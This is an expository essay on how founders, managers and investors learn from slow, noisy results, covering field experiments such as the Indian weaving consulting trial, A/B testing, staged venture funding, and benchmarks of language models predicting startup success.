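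To separate learning from talent, Lafontaine and Shaw also compared businesses that belonged to the same owner, which controls for the ability the owner started with. Shaw concluded that owners should keep gaining experience, though she stressed that failure remains common among repeat owners. This comparison can still mislead, because someone who opens shop after shop until one survives, and then stops, will have a last shop that outlived the others even if they learned nothing. But learning is more plausible here than among venture-backed founders, since an owner can see how several shops turn out in the time it takes one startup to go public.

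Founders can also draw the wrong lesson from failure. *Dealing with Failure* (Eggers and Song, 2015) used a survey of entrepreneurs in China and a sample of venture-backed startups in the United States. Founders who had failed tended to blame outside conditions and rarely changed what they controlled, such as their strategy and planning, according to a press release from NYU Stern, Eggers's business school. NYU Stern reports that founders who changed industry had 23% to 31% slower growth in the Chinese data and an 18% lower chance of a profitable exit in the American data.

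Founders who switch industries may be weaker to begin with, and Eggers warns investors that some switch to avoid facing their own shortcomings as managers. But switching was also associated with worse results among founders who had succeeded before, so the loss of industry knowledge probably explains part of the difference.

*A Market for Lemons* (2017) points out that other studies of repeat founders disagree. It cites Toft-Kehler, Wennberg and Kim (2014), who found failure after a first success and then success again. This resembles the U-shape that Haleblian and Finkelstein found for acquisitions, and the reason may be the same, that founders apply the lessons of their first company too widely in their second.

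Successful founders are older than the stereotype. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Azoulay, Jones and colleagues linked American administrative records on firms, workers and owners. Founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies were 45 on average when they started, compared with about 42 for all founders who went on to hire anyone. Founders who had worked in the same industry as their new company had much higher rates of success.

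Age is a loose measure of practice, because older founders also have more savings and contacts. The industry finding is more useful, and it fits Eggers and Song's. Most of a 45-year-old's experience probably comes from working in other people's companies. An employee sees many product launches, hires and price changes, and how they turn out, at much less personal risk than a founder.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

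If founders learn little from how their companies end, they might learn more from smaller and earlier results. Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and colleagues have tested whether training helps founders get such results. The training teaches them to work like scientists by stating a theory of why customers will want the product, deriving predictions that could turn out false, deciding in advance how to test them, and changing their minds according to the results.

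*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) reports the results of the first trial, held in Milan in 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 116 Italian startups to two groups, gave both ten training sessions, and collected data 16 times over about a year. Founders who learned the scientific approach were more likely to change their business radically and earned more revenue. The evidence that they also dropped more ideas was weak.

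Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) added trials in Milan, Turin and London in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, for a total of 759 firms. The same instructors taught both groups the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests (which show two versions of something to randomly chosen customers and compare the results). The control group could use the tools as it liked, while the other group used them to test stated hypotheses.

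One founder in London sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved, so he should advertise solutions instead of products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as the solution for a particular device. They sold much better than the rest, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Across the four trials, 34% of firms dropped their project while researchers followed them. Training in the scientific approach raised that share by 9.8 percentage points, which implies roughly 39% of trained firms compared with 29% of the others. Trained firms were also more likely to make one or two radical pivots, meaning major changes in what they offered or to whom, and less likely to make none or more than two.

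Revenue also grew faster on average among the trained firms. That result is less certain, because average revenue was only €15,753 and many firms earned nothing, so a few firms with large sales could change the average a lot. The effects pointed the same way in all four trials, which makes a chance result less likely. However, the instructors knew which group they were teaching, and the founders reported their own results by telephone.

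Whether dropping more ideas is good depends on which ideas the founders drop. Camuffo and colleagues treat it as a benefit because it saves money and time for something better. They also think the training makes founders doubt their ideas more, and a founder who only became stricter would drop more good ideas along with the bad ones. The revenue result suggests that trained founders did more than become stricter, but nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned.

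### A/B tests

An A/B test solves two of the problems that make business results hard to interpret. Customers are randomly assigned to versions, so the group that sees the old version shows what would have happened without the change. Each customer is also a separate result, so evidence can accumulate quickly. Suppose 5% of visitors to a website sign up, and a new page would raise that to 6%. By the standard used earlier to tell a 55% manager from a coin, the founder needs about 12,900 visitors to detect the difference. A site with 1,000 visitors a day gets them in 13 days, but a site with 50 a day needs more than eight months. These tests are therefore least useful to the youngest startups, which also know the least about their customers.

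Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji followed about 35,000 technology startups as some of them began to use A/B testing software (*Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, 2022). The relatively few that did improved their performance, measured mainly by web traffic, by 30% to 100% after a year. They also introduced more new products, and the weak ones failed sooner. The study is observational, and a startup might buy testing software when it has hired engineers and expects to grow, so the true effect could be smaller. Web traffic is also only a surrogate measure, an early quantity used in place of a later result such as profit.

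### Paying for information

Investors can also buy early information by funding a startup in stages. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf explain that nobody can know beforehand which startups will work, so an investor pays for a first experiment and keeps the right to stop. In the venture data they present, more than half of the startups lost their investors money, while about 6% returned more than five times the investment.

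Suppose a startup needs $5 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $40 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. An investor who pays everything at once expects to lose $1 million (10% of 40, minus 5). Now suppose the first $1 million pays for a prototype and a trial with customers. A good idea passes the trial 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The investor pays the other $4 million only after a pass, which happens 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The expected profit is

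0.08 × 40 − 1 − 0.26 × 4 = $1.16 million.

The right to stop is worth $2.16 million, the difference between a profit of $1.16 million with it and a loss of $1 million without it. It avoids the second payment 74% of the time, which saves $2.96 million on average, but it costs $0.8 million because the trial rejects one good idea in five.

The same arithmetic shows why cheap tests favour ideas that show results quickly. Take a second startup with the same costs and the same 10% chance of success, but whose customers need years to get used to the product. In an early trial, a good idea now passes only 30% of the time, barely more often than a bad one. If success is worth $40 million, paying in stages now leads to an expected loss of $0.64 million. The investor would back the quick idea if success were worth more than $25.5 million, but the slow one only above $50 million, where the investor might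 as well pay everything at once because the trial would no longer change the decision.

Investors will sometimes accept a long wait for the final result. Ideas are at a disadvantage when their early results do little to predict later ones. A new medicine can take more than ten years to reach patients, but laboratory work and early clinical trials reveal a good deal about it beforehand. About a fifth of the founders in Gompers and colleagues' data were in biotechnology or healthcare.

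A founder with a good theory can sometimes find an early test for a slow idea, which is one argument for teaching founders to start from theory. The trials by Camuffo and colleagues can't show whether this works. They followed firms for at most 16 months, and for nine in London, so a slow idea would have looked much like a bad one.

Investors seem to have moved towards ideas that they can test cheaply. Michael Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that after cloud computing made some kinds of software and internet company much cheaper to start, venture firms in those industries began making small first investments in many more startups, often run by young and inexperienced founders. They gave those startups less help and abandoned more of them after the first round.

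## Can good management be written down and taught?

Camuffo and colleagues taught founders a general way of testing ideas. Established companies depend more on routines, such as how a factory counts its defects and what its managers do with the count. If some routines work better almost everywhere, managers could learn them from a list instead of discovering them from their own late and noisy results.

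### Scoring a factory by telephone

The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began the World Management Survey in 2002 to measure such routines. Interviewers score each factory from 1 to 5 on 18 practices for monitoring work, setting targets and rewarding people. By 2021 the survey had covered more than 13,000 companies and 4,000 schools and hospitals (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*).

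An interviewer telephones a plant manager, who is senior enough to make decisions and close enough to the work to describe it. Managers think they are discussing their daily practices and do not know that anyone is scoring their answers, according to PEDL, a research programme on private enterprise in low-income countries. The interviewers usually know nothing about the company beforehand, so they can't score it higher for being profitable. They ask open questions, which makes it hard for managers to guess the right answer. Supervisors listen to many of the calls and score them separately. An interview takes at least 45 minutes and costs $300 to $500, and 40% to 50% of the companies approached take part.

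One of the 18 practices is performance tracking. The interviewer asks which indicators the manager uses, how often staff measure them, and whether a visitor could tell how the factory was doing by walking through it. The table paraphrases the grid in the World Management Survey's *2010 Manufacturing Survey Instrument* (2010), and the sample answers are invented.

| Score | Performance tracking at the plant | An answer that might earn it |
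|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff track measures now and then, and the measures do not directly show whether the business is meeting its goals | "We add up the output when head office asks for it." |
| 3 | Staff formally track most key indicators, and senior managers oversee this | "The director gets a weekly report on output, defects and late orders." |
| 5 | Staff track performance continuously, and everyone can see the figures | "Each line has a board with today's output and defects, and the team updates it every hour." |

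Several other items deal with the difficulty of learning from results. A plant gets the lowest mark for performance reviews if its managers note only success or failure. It gets the highest mark for review meetings if managers look for the root causes of problems. It gets the highest mark for time horizon if managers turn long-term goals into a "staircase" of short-term targets.

### Do better practices cause better results?

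Companies with higher scores do better, and Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) found this in every country they surveyed. The largest body of evidence comes from a similar questionnaire that the US Census Bureau sent to more than 40,000 American plants. Bloom and Patnaik (2018), in *Management practices and productivity in India*, report that plants using more of the practices were more productive and profitable and grew faster. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) calculated that differences in management practices account for more than 20% of the variation in productivity between plants, at least as much as research spending, computers or workers' skills.

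Almost half of the variation in practices was between plants of the same company, so the chief executive cannot be the explanation for it.

These comparisons do not prove that the practices cause the results. More profitable companies may attract better managers, as PEDL (2017) points out. Following the same companies over time does not solve the problem, because other things, such as machines, may change along with the practices. To find out what the practices do, researchers have to change them in randomly chosen companies and leave others alone.

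### The experiment in Indian weaving plants

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial that began in 2008 in cotton-weaving companies near Mumbai. An international consultancy offered free help to 66 companies, and 17 agreed. All were family-owned, and they averaged about 270 employees and 20 years in business.

The consultants drew up a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. These included recording defects by type, servicing the looms regularly, labeling the yarn in the store, and paying staff bonuses for good performance. The researchers studied 20 plants in detail and randomly chose 14 for treatment and 6 as controls. Consultants spent a month at every plant diagnosing problems and recommending changes. They then spent four more months at the treatment plants, where they helped managers carry out the recommendations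 and sat in on the first daily quality meetings.

Treatment plants went from using 25.6% of the practices to 63.4%. Control plants, which received the recommendations but not the help, increased their use by 12 percentage points. In the 2011 analysis, defects fell by 32% and yarn stocks by 16% in the treatment plants relative to the controls. With data up to November 2011, output was 9.4% higher and total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, was 16.6% higher, according to *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018).

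Because 17 companies is a small sample, Bloom and colleagues recalculated the effect on defects for each of the 12,376 ways to pick 11 treatment companies out of 17. They found that chance alone would produce an effect as large as the real one 1.7% of the time. The effect on yarn stocks did not pass the same test. Two other weaknesses were that the companies had volunteered and that the consultancy that gave the advice also collected the data, although the researchers visited about every other month to check the figures against what they saw in the factories.

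Reverse causation unexpectedly made the practices look less useful than they are. A comparison of plants' practices and defects over time suggested that adopting one more percentage point of the practices went with 0.6% fewer defects. The figure was about 2% when the researchers used only the changes that the experiment had caused. Consultants said that plants with worsening quality were often the keenest to adopt the practices.

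### Why the owners had not learned this themselves

After two decades of results to learn from, the owners of these companies had still not adopted practices that paid for themselves in about a year. The consultants recorded why each practice was missing. At the start, about 15% of practices were missing because the owners had never heard of them, and slightly over 45% because the owners wrongly thought they would not be profitable. Many owners saw no need to record defects because their cloth was as good as their neighbours', and others ran their looms until they broke.

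Owners would have learned little about good management from the size of companies. Bloom and colleagues found that a company's number of employees had a correlation of 0.69 with how many brothers and sons its leading director had, and only 0.22 with its management score. Owners did not trust outsiders with purchasing or money, so a company could grow only as far as the family could supervise it. The best-managed company had a single plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another.

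They would not have learned much from annual profit either. The companies refused to show the researchers their accounts, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the gain from changes in defects, stocks and output. It came to about $325,000 a year per plant, roughly a doubling of profit. Treatment plants had adopted nine or ten more of the 38 practices than control plants (about 25 percentage points), so the gain was an average of about $34,000 a year per extra practice.

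Suppose an owner adopts one of these practices and compares profits before and after. By the standard used earlier to tell a skilled manager from a coin, the number of years needed on each side of the change is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 12.4 × (σ / δ)²,

where δ is the gain and σ is the standard deviation of annual profit for all other reasons. If σ is $100,000, which is modest for a plant of this size, the owner needs more than a century of accounts before the change and another century after it.

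Defects in the treatment plants began to fall about five weeks after the consultants arrived, mainly because managers started using measurements they had mostly been taking already. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects, but only 29% looked at them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on them. A faulty loom could keep spoiling cloth for several weeks. Once managers reviewed defects daily, they could spot the fault and deal with it at the next day's meeting.

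The same records made credit assignment easier because they showed which looms, weavers, yarns and designs produced the most defects. If one design caused many defects, the company could drop it from the catalogue. Owners also let plant managers make more decisions, because daily stock figures made theft easier to detect.

Daily measurement produces results sooner and more often, and connects each result to a cause. It works in weaving because fewer defects are almost always better for the company, so people can recognize an improvement without waiting to see its effect on profit.

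The owners' beliefs still took months to change. To persuade them that maintenance was worth the money, consultants serviced a few trial looms and left the rest alone. The owners could then compare looms with and without maintenance, which they had not been able to do in two decades of business.

### Nine years later

Bloom and colleagues went back in January 2017. Beforehand, the seven members of the research and consulting team each predicted the results, and on average they expected steeper declines than they found. Consultants at one leading firm had a rule of thumb that such improvements lasted about three years.

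| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Every treatment plant had improved by 2011 but then slipped back, rather than continuing to improve on its own as admirers of Toyota's methods might have hoped. The control plants slipped too, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed.

A change of plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices dropped in the treatment plants. Across all the plants, directors also dropped practices when they had less time for the factory or decided a practice was not worth the trouble. Much of what the consultants taught evidently depended on the people they had trained, even though the practices were supposed to be routines anyone could follow.

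Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them. They kept recording defects by type, clearing out old yarn, servicing looms and tracking machine downtime every day. They tended to give up posting written procedures on the factory wall and reviewing defects daily, although the early gains had depended on those reviews. Perhaps there was little left to find once managers had fixed the worst looms. Or managers may have dropped the reviews because they could see the time the meetings took but not the defects they prevented, as in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap.

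By 2017, the practices had spread to the treated companies' other plants, which used about as many of them as the plants where the consultants had worked. Few of them had spread to other companies in the study.

There is less evidence on performance than in the original trial, because the budget paid for only two months of consultants' time. The treated companies ran 51% more looms per employee than the controls. Bloom and colleagues used that figure and a survey of other local weavers to estimate that output per worker was 35% higher. One treated company was closing because its owner had died without close male relatives to take over and the city's growth had made the site worth more as housing. Judging the consultants by which companies survived would have wrongly counted this closure as a failure of management.

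### Other ways of teaching managers

Consulting like that in the Indian trial would have cost companies about $250,000. A consultant could instead work for a share of the extra profit, but Bloom and colleagues doubt this would be practical. The companies hid profits from the tax authorities, and they might have feared that the consultant would raise this year's profit at the expense of profit in later years.

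Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, randomly assigned Colombian makers of car parts to individual consulting, consulting in small groups of companies, or a control group. Group consulting cost about a third as much as individual consulting. Both raised the use of good practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, well below the gain in India, but only group consulting led to growth in employment over the next three years. It is not clear why group consulting did better, and with a sample this size the difference could be partly luck.

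The longest record comes from Italy. In the 1950s the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American factories, and gave other companies loans for American machines. Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) compares companies that took part with eligible ones that lost their places when the United States unexpectedly cut the budget. Bloom and colleagues, citing a 2017 draft, report that productivity at the companies that had sent managers was 15.3% higher after one year and 31.2% higher after ten. The gains from machines alone faded. The comparison is valid only if the cut was unrelated to the companies' prospects. That is plausible because the decision was made abroad, but the companies were not assigned at random.

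The results for very small businesses are weaker. Bloom and Patnaik note that David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff studied shops and workshops in seven countries, including Bangladesh, Chile and Ghana, and found that those with better business practices performed better and were more likely to survive. But when McKenzie and Woodruff (2014) reviewed trials of training for such businesses, few had detected any effect on sales or profits.

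Noise explains much of this. A later review by McKenzie (2021) combined the trials and found an average gain in sales and profits of 5% to 10%. Profits vary widely between small businesses. If their standard deviation is as large as the average profit, the formula above gives about 4,900 trained businesses and 4,900 untrained ones to detect a 5% gain, far more than a typical trial has. Most of the individual studies are therefore too small to distinguish a small gain from none. The effects of lighter help may also fade sooner, since Bloom and colleagues cite two studies in which small companies gradually dropped the practices within three years.

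### Operations and strategy

Most of these practices concern operations. Scur and colleagues acknowledge that the World Management Survey leaves out innovation, finance, pricing, marketing, and decisions about what to open and close, which they say are harder to score on a scale where more is always better. A plant that reduces its defects is better run than before, but a company that lowers its prices or opens more foreign stores may be better or worse off, depending on its competitors and customers.

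Target's venture in Canada had both kinds of problem. Its faulty product database would have earned a low mark for monitoring, and an interviewer could have discovered this in 2013 without waiting for the annual loss. But no score on the grid would have helped the board decide in 2011 whether to buy the leases.

The trial closest to strategy took place in Mexico. Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar (2018) randomly chose some of 432 small and medium-sized businesses to have access to a consultant for a year. Productivity rose, and five years later the businesses that had been offered consulting employed about 50% more people than the others. Marketing, accounting and long-term planning practices improved most. The trial suggests that good advice on these matters exists, but the consultants tailored theirs to each business, so the trial does not provide a list of advice that others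 could apply.

Good operations may also help a company make strategic decisions by giving it better information. The treated Indian companies later adopted more marketing practices, such as regularly analysing their markets and prices, although the consultants had not covered marketing. Whether their choices of market improved as a result is unknown.

### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Tailoring advice to each business is expensive when a person does it but costs almost nothing with a language model. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested such advice in a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Some, chosen at random, could ask a business assistant built on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

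On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. With about 320 people in each group, the formula above implies that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a useful average gain. Adjusting for each business's earlier results would make somewhat smaller effects detectable.

The average also combined two opposite effects. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because each group was compared with similar entrepreneurs who had no assistant. Results for subgroups are less certain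 than results for a whole sample, and the gain for the stronger group is less certain than the loss for the weaker one.

In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they asked about harder problems. In the published analysis, they found no such difference in the questions or in the assistant's advice. Instead, the entrepreneurs differed in which advice they chose to act on.

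Suppose the assistant gives a shopkeeper five suggestions, one of which is to cut prices by 10%. If goods that sell for 100 shillings cost the shop 80, the cut halves the profit on each sale, and the shop must sell twice as much to earn what it earned before. An experienced owner may see this at once and choose another suggestion, but a less experienced one may cut prices, see more customers the same week, and conclude that the advice was good.

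GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models are far more capable, so repeating the trial might produce a better average result. A newer model could perhaps ask about costs before suggesting a price cut. But owners would still have to choose among good suggestions, and the Kenyan results suggest that those who most need advice may be the least able to choose well.

Larger companies have tried AI advice on less routine work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Expert graders rated proposals from individuals with AI about as highly as those from pairs without it. The graders could score a proposal within days, but a new product's sales take years to arrive, and the Kenyan trial is a reason to be cautious about assuming that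 advice that reads well will also make money.

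## Can software pick successful startups from early signs?

Startup investors often wait even longer for results than companies launching a new product do. When they invest, they may know only the founders' work history, what the founders plan to sell, and how a few early users reacted. A successful startup typically takes 8 to 12 years to go public, sell itself or raise a very large sum, according to *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025). But the results of thousands of older startups are already known, so researchers can run a backtest. They give software the early facts about those startups and compare its picks with what happened.

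### What counts as success

Researchers first have to decide which companies to label as successes. Chen and colleagues count founders as successful if their company went public or was sold for more than $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. They count a startup as a failure if it began with $100,000 to $4 million and had no sale, public offering or large later funding within eight years. In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) instead label startups by whether they raise a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. That result is known sooner, but it shows only that investors liked the company.

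Whether a startup counts as a success can depend on which outcome is used as the label. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied a small Chicago venture fund that backs very young companies. Its 26 investments that went on to raise at least $10 million were worth 4.1 times their cost on average, and the 63 that raised less were worth 2.5 times. One of those 63 would be labeled a failure based on funding because it had raised under $1 million, but a buyer paid almost 70 times what the fund had invested.

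The label also affects which early signs look useful. The fund scored 366 startups on their team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. The team score best predicted whether a startup raised $1 million, but it did not predict whether a startup raised more than $10 million. The market and product scores were better predictors of those larger amounts. So software would learn to favour impressive founders if it were trained on first rounds, but good markets and products if it were trained on large rounds.

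Many startups cannot be clearly labeled as successes or failures. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) classed 37,569 startups, most of them in AI, as successes (4%), failures (43%) or ambiguous (53%).

### Scoring guesses about rare successes

Suppose 20 of 1,000 startups succeed. Software that rejects all of them is right 98% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore look at precision, the share of picks that succeed, and recall, the share of all successes that the software picked. Many of them combine the two in the F0.5 score, which favours precision:

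F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

If the software picks 10 startups and 4 succeed, its precision is 40%, its recall is 20% (4 of the 20 successes), and its F0.5 is 0.33. If it picks 50 and 10 succeed, precision is 20%, recall is 50%, and F0.5 is 0.23, even though it found six more successes. For a given number of correct picks, one wrong pick lowers the score as much as four missed successes.

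Venture investors have the opposite priority, because a few companies produce most of their profit. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) stress in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* that missing a top company costs far more than backing a bad one. If one of the six extra successes returned 100 times the investment, the software with the lower score would probably have made more money.

### Nine language models and 9,000 founders

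Chen and colleagues collected profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies that started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile covers only the time before the company began and lists the founder's education, jobs and any sales of earlier companies. The researchers removed names, places and dates, and asked nine language models to predict which founders would succeed.

By the benchmark's definition of success, someone who backed every startup would be right 1.9% of the time. Y Combinator, an American programme that gives new startups small investments and training, is right 3.2% of the time, and leading venture firms 5.6%. The benchmark has a higher share of successes, 9% (810 of 9,000 founders), to make the results less noisy. This also makes every model's precision look better than it would be in practice.

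GPT-4o, for example, picked 16.2% of the successful founders and, by calculation, about 3.9% of the others. Among 10,000 startups with a 1.9% success rate, it would pick 31 of the 190 successes and about 383 of the 9,810 failures, for a precision of 7.4%. The last column of the table shows precision at the same success rate for five of the nine models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Precision if 1.9% succeeded |
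|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 22.1% |

GPT-4o had the highest F0.5 of the nine models. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision because it picked very few founders. Its results imply 42 picks out of 9,000, 24 of them correct.

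The real-world success rate (1.9%) and the benchmark's (9%) are easy to confuse. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026), a preprint, reports 25.1% precision on the benchmark and claims that this is roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund. That multiple seems to come from dividing by the real-world rate. Dividing by the benchmark's rate gives 2.8 times.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several models beat human investors. To compare them, they scaled the investors' figures up in proportion to the success rate, which gives leading firms about 26%, though they acknowledge that precision does not rise in proportion. A conversion like the one in the table gives about 23%, which is the figure *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) uses. GPT-4o's 29.1% is higher than both.

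The comparison is still weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better investor. It chose from a ready-made list, while investors can only back founders who meet them and accept their money. The models were also trained on text written after most of these companies had started. The profiles include the industry, so the predictions could reflect which industries did well in the 2010s.

### Where the signal runs out

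Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, ran more than 120 experiments to see how much could be predicted from these career records. He turned each record into 28 measures, such as how relevant a founder's degree was to the new company, and tried several kinds of statistical model. The best model reached an F0.5 of 28.1% on the half of the data that the benchmark's organisers keep private. It picked 224 of 4,500 founders, and 73 of those it picked had succeeded.

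A single rule, picking every founder who had already sold a company or taken one public, scored 28.9% on a sample of 900 founders, compared with 30.3% for the full model. Founders with no such exit succeeded 8.5% of the time, those with one 22.8%, and those with two 60.0%. This fits Gompers and colleagues' finding that founders whose earlier company had succeeded had an advantage. But 84% of the successful founders had no earlier exit, and Ihlamur found almost nothing in their records that set them apart from those who failed. He attributes this limit to the data, which do not cover the idea, the market or the rest of the team.

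That conclusion may be too strong, because Ihlamur also lists two systems with higher scores on the same benchmark. Policy Induction, in which a language model writes and revises its own investment rules, scored 34.0%. The top system, a model that Vela Research trained by reinforcement learning on founders' known outcomes, scored 36.6%. Either those systems found something he missed, or their scores overstate how well they predict success.

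Vela Research belongs to the venture fund Vela Partners. According to a profile by F4 Fund, two of the benchmark's creators, Yigit Ihlamur and Fuat Alican, are Vela's general partners. They also helped write Policy Induction and another leading system, Random Rule Forest, which scored 28.1%. Yagiz Ihlamur, who ran the 120 experiments, works at Amazon and describes the experiments as independent work, but he has also written a paper with Vela researchers. These links do not make the scores wrong, but Vela presents itself as a leader in AI research and benefits from high scores, and people connected to it wrote the test, hold the private answers and built the best entries.

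One of the Vela papers oversells its result. Mahesh and colleagues had a language model write screening rules as computer code, and the rules reached 37.5% precision and an F0.5 of 25.0%. They say this outperforms GPT-4o, but the F0.5 they report for GPT-4o is slightly higher, at 25.7%.

### Votes on launch day

In PHBench, Ihlamur and colleagues took a different early sign from Product Hunt, a website where makers of new software launch their products and users vote for the ones they like. They matched 67,292 featured launches from 2019 to 2025 with funding records. Of these, 528 (0.78%) were followed by a Series A within 18 months, and the median wait was 265 days.

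Researchers built 144 versions of their software and combined the ones that scored best on a sample with 53 successes. The combination had an F0.5 of 0.284 on that sample and 0.097 on new data. The drop was regression to the mean, because the best versions had scored well partly by luck.

The software still did better than chance on the new data. Of the 50 launches it ranked highest, five led to a Series A, when chance would have given fewer than one. Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that an investor who checked the top 50 of each quarter's 2,400 or so launches would also find about five. That is probably too hopeful, because the test's top 50 came from 13,468 launches, and only 6% of the top 100 had led to a Series A.

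Three Gemini models also ranked the launches, using 11 rounded figures about each one, such as votes and comments, but not the product's name or description. All three did worse than a simple statistical formula. The most capable, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models might do better, especially if they could read what the product does.

Results also depended on the funding market. In the training data available to researchers, 1.29% of 2020 launches led to a Series A, compared with 0.50% of 2022 launches. The software ranked the boom-year launches much better than later ones, although each year had too few successes to measure the difference precisely.

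### Information from after the decision

A backtest is misleading if the software has information that an investor could not have had at the time, a problem called data leakage. Ihlamur and colleagues collected the makers' follower counts in 2026, so the count for a 2019 launch includes seven years of new followers, some of whom probably came because the company did well. Removing the counts lowered their measure of ranking quality only from 0.113 to 0.105, so the leakage seems to have had little effect here.

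Ihlamur and colleagues also put launches from the same year in both the training and test data, so software that ranked a 2021 launch had already learned from other 2021 launches how generous investors were that year. They plan a stricter test in which the software trains on launches up to 2023 and makes predictions about later ones.

Language models create another leak, because they may recognise the founder. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model a profile with no names. It mentioned a consumer genomics company worth over $3 billion and a smaller biotechnology startup that the founder had worked for. Using web search, o3 named the founder in under two minutes.

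They then tested whether models could recognize 300 successful founders. When only the founder's name was hidden, Gemini-2.5-Pro with web search identified 77.0% of them, and DeepSeek-R1 without web search identified 17.2%. With the final profiles, these shares fell to 15.1% and 1.3%. On the less anonymous records, o3's F0.5 was 39.6%, compared with 20.9% on the final profiles. The less anonymous records also contained more genuine information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more of the gap.

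The remaining 1.3% could still matter for a model that makes few picks. If DeepSeek-V3 recognised founders as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, it would recognise about 10 of the 810 successful ones, and it picked only 24 correctly. Chen and colleagues found no sign of such recognition in the model outputs they checked. Their scores are weak evidence of how well an AI agent with web access would predict success, because it could still identify about one successful founder in seven.

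### Companies that nobody funded

Every company in Chen and colleagues' data had raised money, so the software learned only from startups that an investor had already chosen. Researchers call this form of selection bias the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 graduates of elite universities and 1,000 other founders seek funding. In each group, 100 have a strong idea, which succeeds 30% of the time, and the rest have a weak one, which succeeds 2% of the time. Investors fund every elite graduate, but fund other founders only if their idea is strong. The funded elite graduates succeed 4.8% of the time and the other funded founders 30%. Software trained on these results, with only the founders' education as input, would learn to avoid elite graduates, even though the two groups of applicants are equally good.

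Lyonnet and Stern avoided much of this problem by using French government data on 121,936 new companies, most of which never had venture capital. They trained software on companies that started in 1998, 2002 and 2006, using more than 100 facts about each founder and company, and tested it on companies that started in 2010. But the data cannot show how an unfunded company would have done with an investor's money, which an investor needs to know.

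### Software against investors

Lyonnet and Stern found that investors often backed companies that the software ranked highly. The median venture-backed company ranked above 83% of all companies in the software's estimate of its chance of a sale or public offering. But investors also backed companies that the software predicted would do badly, and passed over some that did well. Dropping the half of their companies that the software ranked lowest would have raised the average return multiple by 40%. Backing only the companies that the software ranked in the top 1% of all companies would have raised it by nearly 200%.

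Those returns are estimates, because an unfunded company has no investment return to measure. Nanda's (2025) *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"* describes the outcomes in the data as survival and revenue after five and seven years. A company can have good revenue and still be a poor venture investment, or not want an investor. When Lyonnet and Stern considered only companies in the industries and places where venture firms invest, the gain from the software's top picks fell to 50%.

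Diag Davenport's *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about American investors. LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* reports that Davenport used data on 16,054 startups from accelerators, programmes like Y Combinator, training software on those from 2009 to 2013 and testing it on those from 2014 to 2016. About half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning the software predicted they would earn less than an easily available alternative, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). Putting that money in an index of large American companies would have raised the investors' total return by 10%, before fees.

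Jang and Kaplan object that Davenport's source, the PitchBook database, contains current information about companies, not what investors knew when they decided whether to invest. If a startup's record grew as it succeeded, the software had clues to that success that were not available to investors at the time.

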